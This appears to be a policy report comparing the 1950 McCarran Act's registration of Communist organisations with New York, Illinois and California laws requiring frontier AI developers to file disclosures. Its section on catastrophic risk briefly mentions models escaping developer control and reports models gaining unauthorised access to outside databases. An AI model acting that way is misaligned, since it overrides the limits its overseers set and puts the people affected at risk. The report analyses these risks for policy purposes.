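# Mandatory registration of organisations deemed dangerous: the McCarran Act of 1950 and frontier AI developers

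## The 1950 registration law and the frontier AI laws in outline

The Internal Security Act of 1950, known as the McCarran Act after its author, Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada, required Communist organisations in the United States to register with the Attorney General and took certain rights away from their members. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCarran Internal Security Act of 1950*, the government named the Communist Party and 24 other organisations under the act, and none of them registered. In 1965 the Supreme Court held in *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* that the government could not compel individual members to register, and in 1968 Congress dropped the requirement for organisations.

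Three states now have laws that require the largest developers of advanced AI models to disclose information about themselves and their work. New York and Illinois come closest to creating a register, because from 1 January 2027 each will require such a company to file a statement before it may develop, deploy or operate one of these models in the state. Lawmakers in both periods singled out a class of organisations as a possible source of grave harm and required them to identify themselves. But Congress aimed the 1950 Act at a political association, while the states are regulating companies that make a product. The First Amendment protects political association much more strongly than it protects a business selling software, so a provision that was oppressive in 1950 may be unremarkable when applied to AI developers.

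This report compares the design of the 1950 Act with that of the state frontier AI laws, which have separate origins. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, traces California's approach to an earlier California report on frontier AI policy and describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's. The 1950 Act is a useful comparison because it has been passed, litigated and repealed, so we can see which of its mechanisms failed and look for the same mechanisms in the new laws.

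### Registration, bans, licences and incident reports

A registration regime is a law that requires every organisation in a class to identify itself to the government and file set information. A ban forbids the organisation or the activity outright. Under a licensing regime, an applicant must wait while an official examines its application, and the official can refuse it. Incident reporting requires a company to file only after something goes wrong.

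The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires both registration and incident reporting. A large developer must file its statement and keep it current even if its models have never harmed anyone. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened.

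New York's filing requirement is close to the line between registration and licensing. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company may not operate a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence requirement, but the section contains no step at which an official approves or rejects anything. The developer files, pays its share of the office's running costs and may then operate, and the office publishes a list of those who have filed. One clause also uses the phrase "at the time of registration".

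Most of the 1950 Act's force came from its second stage, which imposed disabilities. A disability, in the legal sense, is the loss of a right or benefit, such as the right to a passport, because of a person's or organisation's status. *Disclosure-then-disability* is a design in which the law first makes an organisation disclose itself and its members, then takes rights away based on what it disclosed.

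U.S. Congress' *Internal Security Act of 1950* (1950) required what it called a Communist-action organisation (roughly, a body under the control of the foreign power that directed world Communism) to register and hand over its members' names. Section 6 then made it unlawful for a member who knew of the registration to apply for a passport, and for a federal official who knew or had reason to believe he was a member to issue him one. A draughtsman who knew his organisation had registered could not lawfully apply for a passport to visit his brother in France, even if he had never spied on anyone or planned to.

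Refusing to register would not have protected an organisation's members. The Act also created a five-member Subversive Activities Control Board (the Board), which could order an organisation to register. The same disabilities applied once the order became final, either because the courts had upheld it or because the time for seeking review had passed. The Board had to announce that the order was final in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and publication counted as notice to every member.

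The passport rule was status-based, meaning that it applied because of what a person was rather than what he did. The same Act also had conduct-based rules, including a ban on federal employees passing classified information to foreign agents without authorisation. The New York and Illinois filing duties are status-based too, since they depend on the size of a company and of its models. Unlike the passport rule, however, neither state's filing provision takes a right away from a company, or from anyone who works there, because the company has filed.

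### The danger that Congress described

Congress passed the bill in September 1950, three months into the Korean War. The year before, the Soviet Union had developed atomic weapons and the Communists had won in China. In January 1950 a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury in a case about spying for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American atomic bomb, then confessed to being a Soviet spy, and his confession eventually led to the arrest of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that 205 State Department employees were members of the Communist Party, a figure he changed in later speeches to 81 and then 57.

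McCarthy had little to support his numbers, but Soviet files that became accessible after the Cold War showed that more than 500 Americans had spied or worked for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and 1940s, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *The Internal Security Act* (1950). This is good evidence of a threat but much weaker evidence for a registration law, because a working spy is very unlikely to appear on a membership list filed with the Attorney General.

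McCarran chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and had enough votes to pass the bill. Some opponents, including Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, tried to defeat it by making it harsher. They proposed letting the President detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. The First Amendment Encyclopedia calls this a miscalculation, because Congress accepted the addition and passed the bill.

Section 2 of the Act lists fifteen findings. Congress declared that a world Communist movement existed, that it aimed to set up dictatorships by means including espionage, sabotage and terrorism, and that the Communist government of one foreign country directed it. (The section never names the Soviet Union.) Congress found that the movement's organisations in other countries called themselves political parties but were sections of a single foreign-run body. They worked largely through "fronts", groups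 that hid their true purpose and membership and so drew money from people who would not have given it had they known. According to the findings, the American branch had thousands of disciplined adherents waiting for a war, a political division or an economic crisis in which they could overthrow the government. Congress called all this "a clear and present danger", the courts' phrase for speech harmful enough to punish.

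Some of these findings correspond to particular restrictions on members of registered organisations. Congress found that the movement needed international travel to operate, and it barred members from using passports. It also found that people who knowingly took part had in effect transferred their allegiance abroad, and it barred members from non-elective federal jobs.

None of the fifteen findings explains why Congress chose to expose the Party rather than try to outlaw it. The passage on fronts comes closest. If the movement drew strength from concealment, a law that put its officers, accounts and members on file would attack that strength directly. A ban might only have driven the movement further into hiding, though Congress did not include that point in the findings. There was also a legal reason not to ban the Party, since an outlawed party that filed its membership list would be confessing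 to a crime. Congress therefore provided in section 4 that membership of a Communist organisation, or office in one, was not in itself a crime, and that prosecutors could not use the fact of a person's registration as evidence against them. The question in *Albertson* was whether this protection was sufficient.

### Truman's veto

President Harry Truman vetoed the bill on 22 September in a long message to the House (Truman Library, 1950). The Departments of Justice, Defense and State and the Central Intelligence Agency had all advised him that the bill would damage their own security work. Truman accepted that the dangers of communism were serious and that making Communist organisations disclose themselves was "a simple and attractive" idea. But he objected that it would not work, calling it "about as practical as requiring thieves to register with the sheriff".

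Truman predicted that the Party would not register voluntarily, so the Attorney General would have to ask the Board to order it to. The Attorney General would then need to prove what kind of organisation it was, partly from its leaders' attitudes and states of mind, in hearings where both sides could call and cross-examine witnesses. Truman pointed out that the trial of eleven Communist leaders under the Smith Act, which the government already relied on, had taken nine months on much narrower issues. The FBI would also have to reveal confidential sources to make the case. He estimated that the whole process, including appeals, would take two to four years. The leaders could then dissolve the organisation and start another with a new name and new nominal officers, and the government would have to begin again.

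Truman also thought all this effort would achieve very little. The FBI already had "very complete sources of information" on the Communist movement, and the government already denied Communists passports and federal jobs and denied their organisations tax exemptions. He feared for free expression too, mainly because the test for a Communist front was so loose that it might catch a group campaigning for cheap housing. He used Congress's own phrase against the registration provisions, calling them a clear and present danger to American institutions.

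Time reported that House members began shouting for a vote as soon as they had glanced at their copies of the veto message. Minutes after the clerk finished reading it, they overrode the veto by 286 to 48 without debate. The Senate completed the override on 23 September.

Truman was right that no organisation would register, but the legal process took much longer than the two to four years he predicted. The Communist Party challenged its registration order in court, and the Supreme Court upheld the order only in 1961.

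### The frontier AI laws

All three states define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on a broad set of data and adaptable to many different tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a handful of models had passed that mark when the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies have the heaviest duties.

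The states regulate frontier AI developers because of what the statutes call catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape the control of its developer or user. It might also, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder or theft if a human did it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents are evidence that some of these capabilities exist, but they do not establish how likely a disaster on the statutory scale is.

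California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect at the start of 2026, the National Law Review reported. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, with many of its law's duties delayed until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the President should be passing similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York and Illinois also require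 a disclosure statement.

The state legislatures also wrote findings, but theirs are more tentative than those of 1950. Congress had declared that a conspiracy existed and that the Communist movement in the United States was part of it. California's Legislature found only that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" if developers are careless (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Congress believed it already knew what the Party was and used registration to trigger penalties, whereas the states are less sure of the danger and want information partly to decide what else to do.

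Truman's objection has less force against registrants of this kind. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue sells its product openly and cannot easily dissolve and re-form under another name while keeping its customers and computers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states in its legislative findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. An inadequate filing therefore seems more likely than an outright refusal to file, though nobody can check that guess before the first statements are due in January 2027.

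## Which organisations must register

A registration law must define the organisations it covers precisely enough for an official to identify them. In 1950 Congress defined them by who controlled them and what their purpose was. The states define frontier AI developers by size, with one threshold for computing and another for revenue. Criteria based on control and purpose target the danger lawmakers have in mind, but someone has to judge whether an organisation meets them, and the 1950 Act directed those making that judgement to consider people's opinions. Size is much easier to assess but only loosely related to danger.

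### The definitions of 1950

Congress set two conditions for a Communist-action organisation in section 3(3). The foreign power behind the world Communist movement had to substantially direct, dominate or control the organisation, and the organisation had to operate primarily to advance the movement's objectives. A trade union that admired the Soviet Union but ran its own affairs would have failed the first condition, and a Soviet trading firm in New York whose business was selling furs would presumably have failed the second. The definition also covered the sections, branches and cells of an organisation that met both conditions but had not complied with the registration requirements.

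The McCarran Act defined "organisation" to include any group of people who had joined together, even temporarily, to act on any subject, so a committee formed to circulate one petition qualified.

Section 3(4) defined a Communist-front organisation as one that was substantially controlled by a Communist-action organisation and operated primarily to aid and support such an organisation, a Communist foreign government or the world Communist movement.

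Control of this kind is usually hidden, so Congress told the Board what to look at. Under section 13(e) the Board had to consider the extent to which an organisation:

1. made and carried out its policies on the foreign power's directives, or to put that power's policies into effect;
2. held views and policies that did "not deviate" from those of the foreign power;
3. received money or other aid from it;
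4. sent members abroad for training in the movement's principles or tactics;
5. reported to it;
6. had leaders, or a substantial number of members, who accepted its discipline;
7. kept its membership, records or meetings secret;
8. had leaders, or a substantial number of members, who put their obligations to it above their allegiance to the United States.

The Act did not weight these factors or require a minimum number of them. Some concern payments, training trips and reports, which an investigator can document from records. But the Board would have had to infer allegiance from what people said and did.

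### Agreement with Moscow as evidence

The second factor made an organisation's opinions evidence of who controlled it. Suppose a pacifist group in 1951 called for American troops to leave Korea, which Moscow also wanted. If the Attorney General brought a case against the group, the Board had to take this agreement into account, even though the Act did not make the group's opinion a crime and section 1(b) declared that nothing in the Act limited freedom of speech. The group could weaken that part of the case only by disagreeing with the Soviet Union more often or stating fewer opinions.

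The factor has some merit, because people who take orders tend to agree with whoever gives them, and the timing of their agreement can be revealing. The American Communist Party campaigned against Nazi Germany until the Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939. It then opposed American help for Britain until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, when it reversed its position again. It is hard to explain these reversals as independent thought, since each followed a change in Soviet policy.

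Under section 13(e)(2), however, the Board had to consider how far a group's views failed to deviate from Moscow's, which included ordinary, steady agreement as well as sudden reversals. The value of such evidence depends on how many independent groups agree for their own reasons. To illustrate with invented percentages, if every group under Moscow's control supported public housing and 80% of independent left-wing groups did too, that support would be only 1.25 times as likely from a controlled group as from an independent one (1 ÷ 0.8), which should barely change a fair-minded judge's view. If only 5% of independent groups would have followed the 1939 reversal, the ratio for that evidence would be 20. The Act required the Board to consider both kinds of agreement but gave no guidance on telling them apart.

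A group's opinions counted for more in the test for Communist fronts. Section 13(f) listed only four factors: shared leadership, sources of support, the use of the group's money and people, and the extent to which its policy positions did not deviate from those of any Communist-action organisation, any Communist foreign government or the Communist movement. Truman feared that this loose test would catch campaigners for low-cost housing.

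The secrecy factor had a different fault. It covered concealment meant to hide foreign control, or for the purpose "of expediting or promoting" the organisation's objectives. The second purpose fits almost any group that keeps its membership list private so that members will not leave. The Act itself gave members a good reason to want privacy, since they could lose a passport or a job if exposed, and the Board then had to treat that privacy as a sign of Communist control.

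### The computing and revenue thresholds

The state AI laws instead use two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, affiliates included. Under the New York State Senate's text, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, but it has to file a disclosure statement only if it is also above the revenue threshold. The law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York, unlike California, exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state.

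The word "affiliate" has a narrower meaning in New York law than it had in the 1950 Act. In New York, an affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. Under the 1950 Act, anyone who gave or lent money to an organisation, for any purpose, was conclusively presumed to be affiliated with it.

The European Union set its compute threshold ten times lower than the states did. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption applies regardless of the developer's revenue, but the developer can try to rebut it. Under the state laws, however, a company above both the compute and revenue thresholds must file even if it can show that its models are safe.

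The New York State Legislature originally wrote a more elaborate definition into its law. A model counted as a frontier model if it required more than 10^26 operations and the computing for it cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also counted if it was distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on that model's outputs to acquire similar abilities, and the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The developer also had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

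Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to replace its tests with California's. The amendments removed both the distillation test and the computing-cost tests. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written between the signing and the amendments, had predicted that the distillation test would survive.

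### A model on each side of the line

Engineers estimate the computing needed for a training run with a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter during training takes about four more.

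Take a developer planning a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is just below the state threshold. With 42 trillion tokens, the result is 1.008 × 10^26, just above it. The second model was trained on 5% more text, and users would be unlikely to notice a difference between the two.

The first developer would probably also have to register. The state laws count operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run, and this developer can use only 4 × 10^24 more before reaching the threshold of 10^26. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry observers who put this later training at 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute. If the share is 10%, the developer's total is 9.6 × 10^25 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.07 × 10^26.

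New York's definition leaves unclear what else counts toward the total. Developers restart failed runs, abandon experiments and use models to generate artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting discarded branches, repeated computation and the larger "teacher" model in distillation, because developers could otherwise leave much of their work out. Including or excluding any one of these could determine whether a company within 5% of the threshold must register.

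Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much computing a developer used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, thought in mid-2025 that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that spans the state threshold. When Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate the computing behind models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An official would therefore depend on the developer's own records, which can establish the figure once the state has settled its counting rules. No record could have established in the same way how far a group's views deviated from Moscow's.

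### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers chose computing power as a measure because regulators could observe it and use it to estimate a model's abilities. Caputo (2025) explains that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took so much hardware that regulators could see which companies were scaling it up, and that "scaling laws" roughly predicted what the resulting model could do. Caputo also describes growing evidence that the period when this was true is ending.

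Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as an example. It improved on earlier models largely by doing more computation while answering a question, which a training compute threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month.

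They propose that the law should pick out companies by their own characteristics. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that a legislator with no technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

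Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. They supervise banks as institutions because a problem inside a bank can make its products dangerous overnight. Similarly, some of the worst AI failures the two describe are not properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might do what a single large one could, even if each had used too little computing to be covered by rules about models. Such rules also have to define a new model, which is difficult when developers keep adjusting old ones. A rule about companies could avoid this problem by requiring reports at regular intervals.

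The state laws already take this approach in part. They apply to developers based on the computing they use, but a large developer's published safety framework must also cover its internal governance and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mixture like this a sensible intermediate step.

They address the objection that a company might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spent $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few companies. This seems right for the largest developers, and New York's affiliate rule similarly counts affiliated companies together when measuring revenue.

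The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders. They say that rules for the leading companies would still be necessary, but concede that they have no very good answer for the rest.

The Institute for Law & AI had taken the opposite side three months earlier. For the time being, it preferred computing thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level ones, because it thought a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk. It accepted that any fixed figure would become obsolete. The two sides therefore disagree about which imperfect proxy is better, and spending has its own weaknesses. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion threshold might have missed the company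 in 2023, and by late 2026 it was spending that much about every nine days.

The sample clause also depends on purpose, because it counts spending on models built with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning at or above the level of a typical human. A company could argue that its aim was narrower, and an official would then have to read its business plans and public statements to determine what it was trying to build. Such an inquiry concerns a product, so it is far milder than the Board's questions about allegiance, but it is less simple than counting operations.

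Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), replying to a later post by Ball, argues that the debate wrongly treats AI as a single object of governance, when it is a system of layers in which different interventions work differently. This criticism also applies to company-level rules. A large technology firm may train models, rent out computing power and sell office software, so a law that covers the whole firm still has to specify which of these activities it regulates.

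According to Lawfare, officials in the federal executive branch are actively considering a plan for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. The plan would raise the same problem, because someone would still have to define a frontier developer.

### Who is missed and who is caught by mistake

Distilled models are the clearest gap in the state laws. A large frontier developer that distils its own model is already on the register, although the smaller model may fall outside the rules that apply to each frontier model. A different company that distils the model does not have to register if it has never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. New York's original $5 million test was aimed at this case. A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model also appears to be outside the law, because New York defines a frontier developer by the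 computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

The revenue threshold leaves out a different group, developers that have raised a lot of money but sold little. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sold nothing would be a frontier developer, so it would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about any model it released. But because it had no revenue, it would not have to file a disclosure statement or publish a safety framework. New York's first version would have given it the full set of duties if its computing had cost more than $100 million, and so would Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause if its yearly research spending passed $1 billion. The switch to revenue made the law simpler and matched it to California's, but it exempted such laboratories from the additional duties.

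The revenue test can also cover companies that have little to do with AI, since the states count all of a company's income. Epoch's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 operations includes one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which Epoch estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, about a ninth of the state threshold. If an oil company used ten times as much computation to train a model for its own engineers, and did any of the work in New York, it would have to file on the same terms as OpenAI.

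Foreign developers have no exemption. New York's law covers any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is therefore probably deploying it in New York.

It is less clear whether such a company would reach the computing threshold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from March 2026, based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Alibaba scored 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424, while the top-rated company, Anthropic, scored 1,503. The year before, neither Chinese company had a model on Epoch's list of those it could confidently place above even the European line, although Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. The two companies' newer models may well be larger. Still, both companies came close to the leaders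 soon after Epoch's list.

Registration would do little about an open-weight model, because people can go on copying it whether or not its developer has filed. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. New York may be able to use a register of large companies to identify who is at the frontier today, but it will not learn from the register who is using abilities that were at the frontier last year.

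The remaining group that a critic might call wrongly included is careful large firms, since a company with excellent security must register alongside a careless one. In 1950 a mistaken registration would have been serious, because the Board would have been declaring that the organisation served a foreign power. New York's list identifies a company only as large, and the main burden of a needless filing is some paperwork and a share of the office's costs. A legislature can therefore accept many more mistaken registrations under New York's law than under the 1950 Act.

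### How quickly a fixed threshold dates

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new and slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year.

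These are costs of running models, whereas the state laws count operations in training, so the 13-fold figure doesn't directly measure how quickly the 10^26 threshold will become outdated. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, and Roodman and Bye suggest that competition also reduces an early price premium. But some of it comes from smaller models matching what once required larger ones, and developers can often train smaller models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by only a factor of three a year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the state laws' threshold.

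More and more models will cross the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which counts released models, expects between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Many of these will no longer be near the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering large models that have become ordinary while missing small ones that are very capable. The register will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, because it lists companies, and one company may train a dozen models.

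A legislature can partly address this problem by letting another body revise the figure. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment. New York's office can recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports, which begin in 2028. At the rates above, the 10^26 figure could be badly out of date by the time a recommendation became law.

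### What a test of dangerousness would measure

A legislature could instead try to define dangerous developers directly. In a similar proposal, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks, and revise it as the technology changes. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model gives useful help in making a pathogen. The result would depend on what the software can do, regardless of the company's opinions.

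Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this can work yet. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. A capability test would also discourage developers from looking for dangerous properties, because a company that tested its models thoroughly and published an alarming result would have to register, while one that ran no tests could stay off the list. The state laws avoid this by using size to decide who is covered, including who must be on New York's register, and then requiring the large developers to assess catastrophic risk.

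Capability is only part of what makes a developer dangerous. Two companies might own equally powerful models, but one might guard the weights closely while the other lets contractors copy them. A test of the organisation would have to look at things like thefts, unreported incidents and broken safety commitments, which an investigator can document without asking what anybody believes.

The next question, whether the company's leaders take the risks seriously, would be harder to answer. The easiest evidence would be their own statements. A chief executive who called fears of AI exaggerated would look reckless, and one who warned of human extinction might look like someone knowingly building a dangerous product. If officials had their own view of the risk, they would start to treat agreement with it as a sign of safety. This would repeat the non-deviation factor from the 1950 list, with the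 government's opinion in place of Moscow's. Other factors on that list could return just as easily. Money from a foreign government is real evidence of foreign influence, but sharing that government's enthusiasm for open-weight models is very weak evidence.

Unwritten standards carry the same risk. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, a developer cannot know whether its public criticism of the administration is one of the criteria.

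A legislature can check a proposed factor by asking whether a company could change the result by changing only what it says. A theft of model weights would count whatever the company said about AI, whereas a group before the Board could have improved its position under the second factor just by passing different resolutions. A legislature that wanted a dangerousness test could forbid officials to consider a developer's views on AI or AI policy, but it would need to put that prohibition in the list of factors itself. The 1950 Act put its promise about free speech in section 1, but section 13 required the Board to examine a group's views.

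## Who decides that an organisation is covered, and how long it takes

Under the 1950 Act, the Subversive Activities Control Board decided whether an organisation had to register, after a hearing that resembled a trial. The Communist Party's case took almost eleven years to produce a final order, but the procedure let the Party challenge the evidence against it and discredit three of the government's witnesses. An AI developer in New York determines for itself whether it is covered, by comparing its computing and revenue with two thresholds in the state's statute.

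### The procedure under the 1950 Act

The Act required Communist organisations to come forward within 30 days of its passage. If one did not, the government had to bring a case against it. Justice Felix Frankfurter described the stages in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Communist Party of the United States v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1961):

1. The Attorney General petitioned the Board for an order, if he had reason to believe that an organisation should have registered and had not.
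2. The Board held a public hearing, at which it could compel people to testify and produce documents.
3. The Board considered the eight factors that Congress had listed and wrote a report of its findings.
4. It then either ordered the organisation to register or dismissed the petition.
5. The organisation could ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to set the order aside. The court had to accept the Board's findings of fact if a preponderance of the evidence supported them, meaning that they were more likely true than not. It could also send the case back for new evidence.
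6. The losing side could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Court could decline.
7. The order became final when the courts had finished with it or the time for appealing had run out. The organisation then had 30 days to register.

Members lost their passports and jobs only once the order was final. An organisation had good reason to appeal even if it expected to lose, because each year in court postponed these penalties.

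### Eleven years of litigation

The Attorney General filed his petition against the Party two months after the Act became law.

| Date | Event | Months since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 1950 | The Attorney General petitions the Board | 0 |
| 23 April 1951 | Hearings begin | 5 |
| 1 July 1952 | Hearings end | 19 |
| 20 April 1953 | The Board orders the Party to register | 29 |
| 23 December 1954 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the order | 49 |
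| 30 April 1956 | The Supreme Court sends the case back to the Board | 65 |
| 18 December 1956 | The Board reaches the same conclusion again | 73 |
| 9 January 1958 | The D.C. Circuit sends the case back a second time | 86 |
| 1959 | The Board reaches the same conclusion a third time | about 100 |
| 5 June 1961 | The Supreme Court upholds the order by 5 to 4 | 126 |
| 20 October 1961 | The order becomes final | 131 |

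Twenty-two witnesses testified for the Attorney General at the first hearings and three for the Party. The Board admitted 507 exhibits, many of them book-length, and the transcript ran to more than 14,000 pages. The Party sued twice to stop the hearings and failed both times. Even so, the Board needed only 29 months to issue its first order. Appeals and rehearings took the other 102 months.

Part of the difficulty was that the Board had to decide what counted as Soviet control. The Party argued that the Soviet Union "controlled" it only if Moscow could force it to obey. Judge Prettyman (1958) rejected this for the D.C. Circuit in *Communist Party of the United States v. Subversive Activities Control Board*. He held that an organisation was also under Soviet direction if it willingly followed Soviet directions through repeated changes of policy, even if nobody could have compelled it. The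 government therefore had to prove a pattern of obedience over many years, and it relied heavily on former Communists.

Testimony from three of these witnesses led to the first remand (an order sending a case back to a lower body). While its first appeal was pending, the Party told the D.C. Circuit that Paul Crouch, Manning Johnson and Harvey Matusow were professional informers who had lied under oath. The government did not deny this, but argued that it could win without them. Their direct testimony filled 668 pages, less than 5% of the transcript. But Frankfurter, writing for the majority in 1956, noted that the Board's report cited the three men 85 times, in support of its findings on all eight factors. He held that an appeals court could not fix this by finding the remaining evidence sufficient. The Board had to remove any discredited testimony and decide again.

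Justice Tom Clark, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Party's lawyers had already questioned the three witnesses at length about their honesty, Crouch for 810 pages. The Board then struck out their testimony and reached the same conclusion in under eight months, which supports Clark's view that the testimony had not decided the case. Still, only the Board could say how much its first decision had depended on it.

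The second remand concerned the FBI's files. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Party was entitled to see documents about another witness, Mary Markward. Government lawyers then discovered FBI recordings of interviews with Louis Budenz, a former managing editor of the Communist *Daily Worker*. By then Budenz's heart condition was so serious that further cross-examination might have killed him. The Board struck only the parts of his testimony that the recordings covered. Truman had warned in his veto message that the FBI would have to expose confidential sources to win these cases, and the courts did make it hand over some records.

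After the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1961, Assistant Attorney General J. Walter Yeagley wrote to the Central Intelligence Agency that the order would become final on 20 October and that the disabilities on Party members were "now operative". The agency's files contain his letter and the agency's reply, Cabell's *Letter to Honorable J. Walter Yeagley from C. P. Cabell* (1961).

### The petitions against alleged fronts

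The delay also held up the cases against alleged Communist fronts. A front was by definition controlled by a Communist-action organisation, so the government could not win a case against one until it had proved that the Party was such an organisation. The Attorney General petitioned against the Civil Rights Congress on 22 April 1953, two days after the Board's order against the Party. *Tooling up for Mass Repression*, an article written when the Attorney General had filed twelve petitions, argued that the Board would judge organisations largely by the causes they promoted and so would have power over those causes too.

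Reed's *Register to the United States. Subversive Activities Control Board records* (2011) lists cases against 21 alleged fronts by 1963, not counting two trade unions. The Board had issued reports on 15 of them by the end of 1960, but none of the 21 ever registered. Many of the orders were pending in the D.C. Circuit while the Party's case went on. Deciding the Labor Youth League's appeal, Prettyman mentioned ten other cases in this position. In April 1956, for example, the Board ordered the United May Day Committee to register, but the court did not rule on its appeal until December 1963, in *Weinstock v. Subversive Activities Control Board*.

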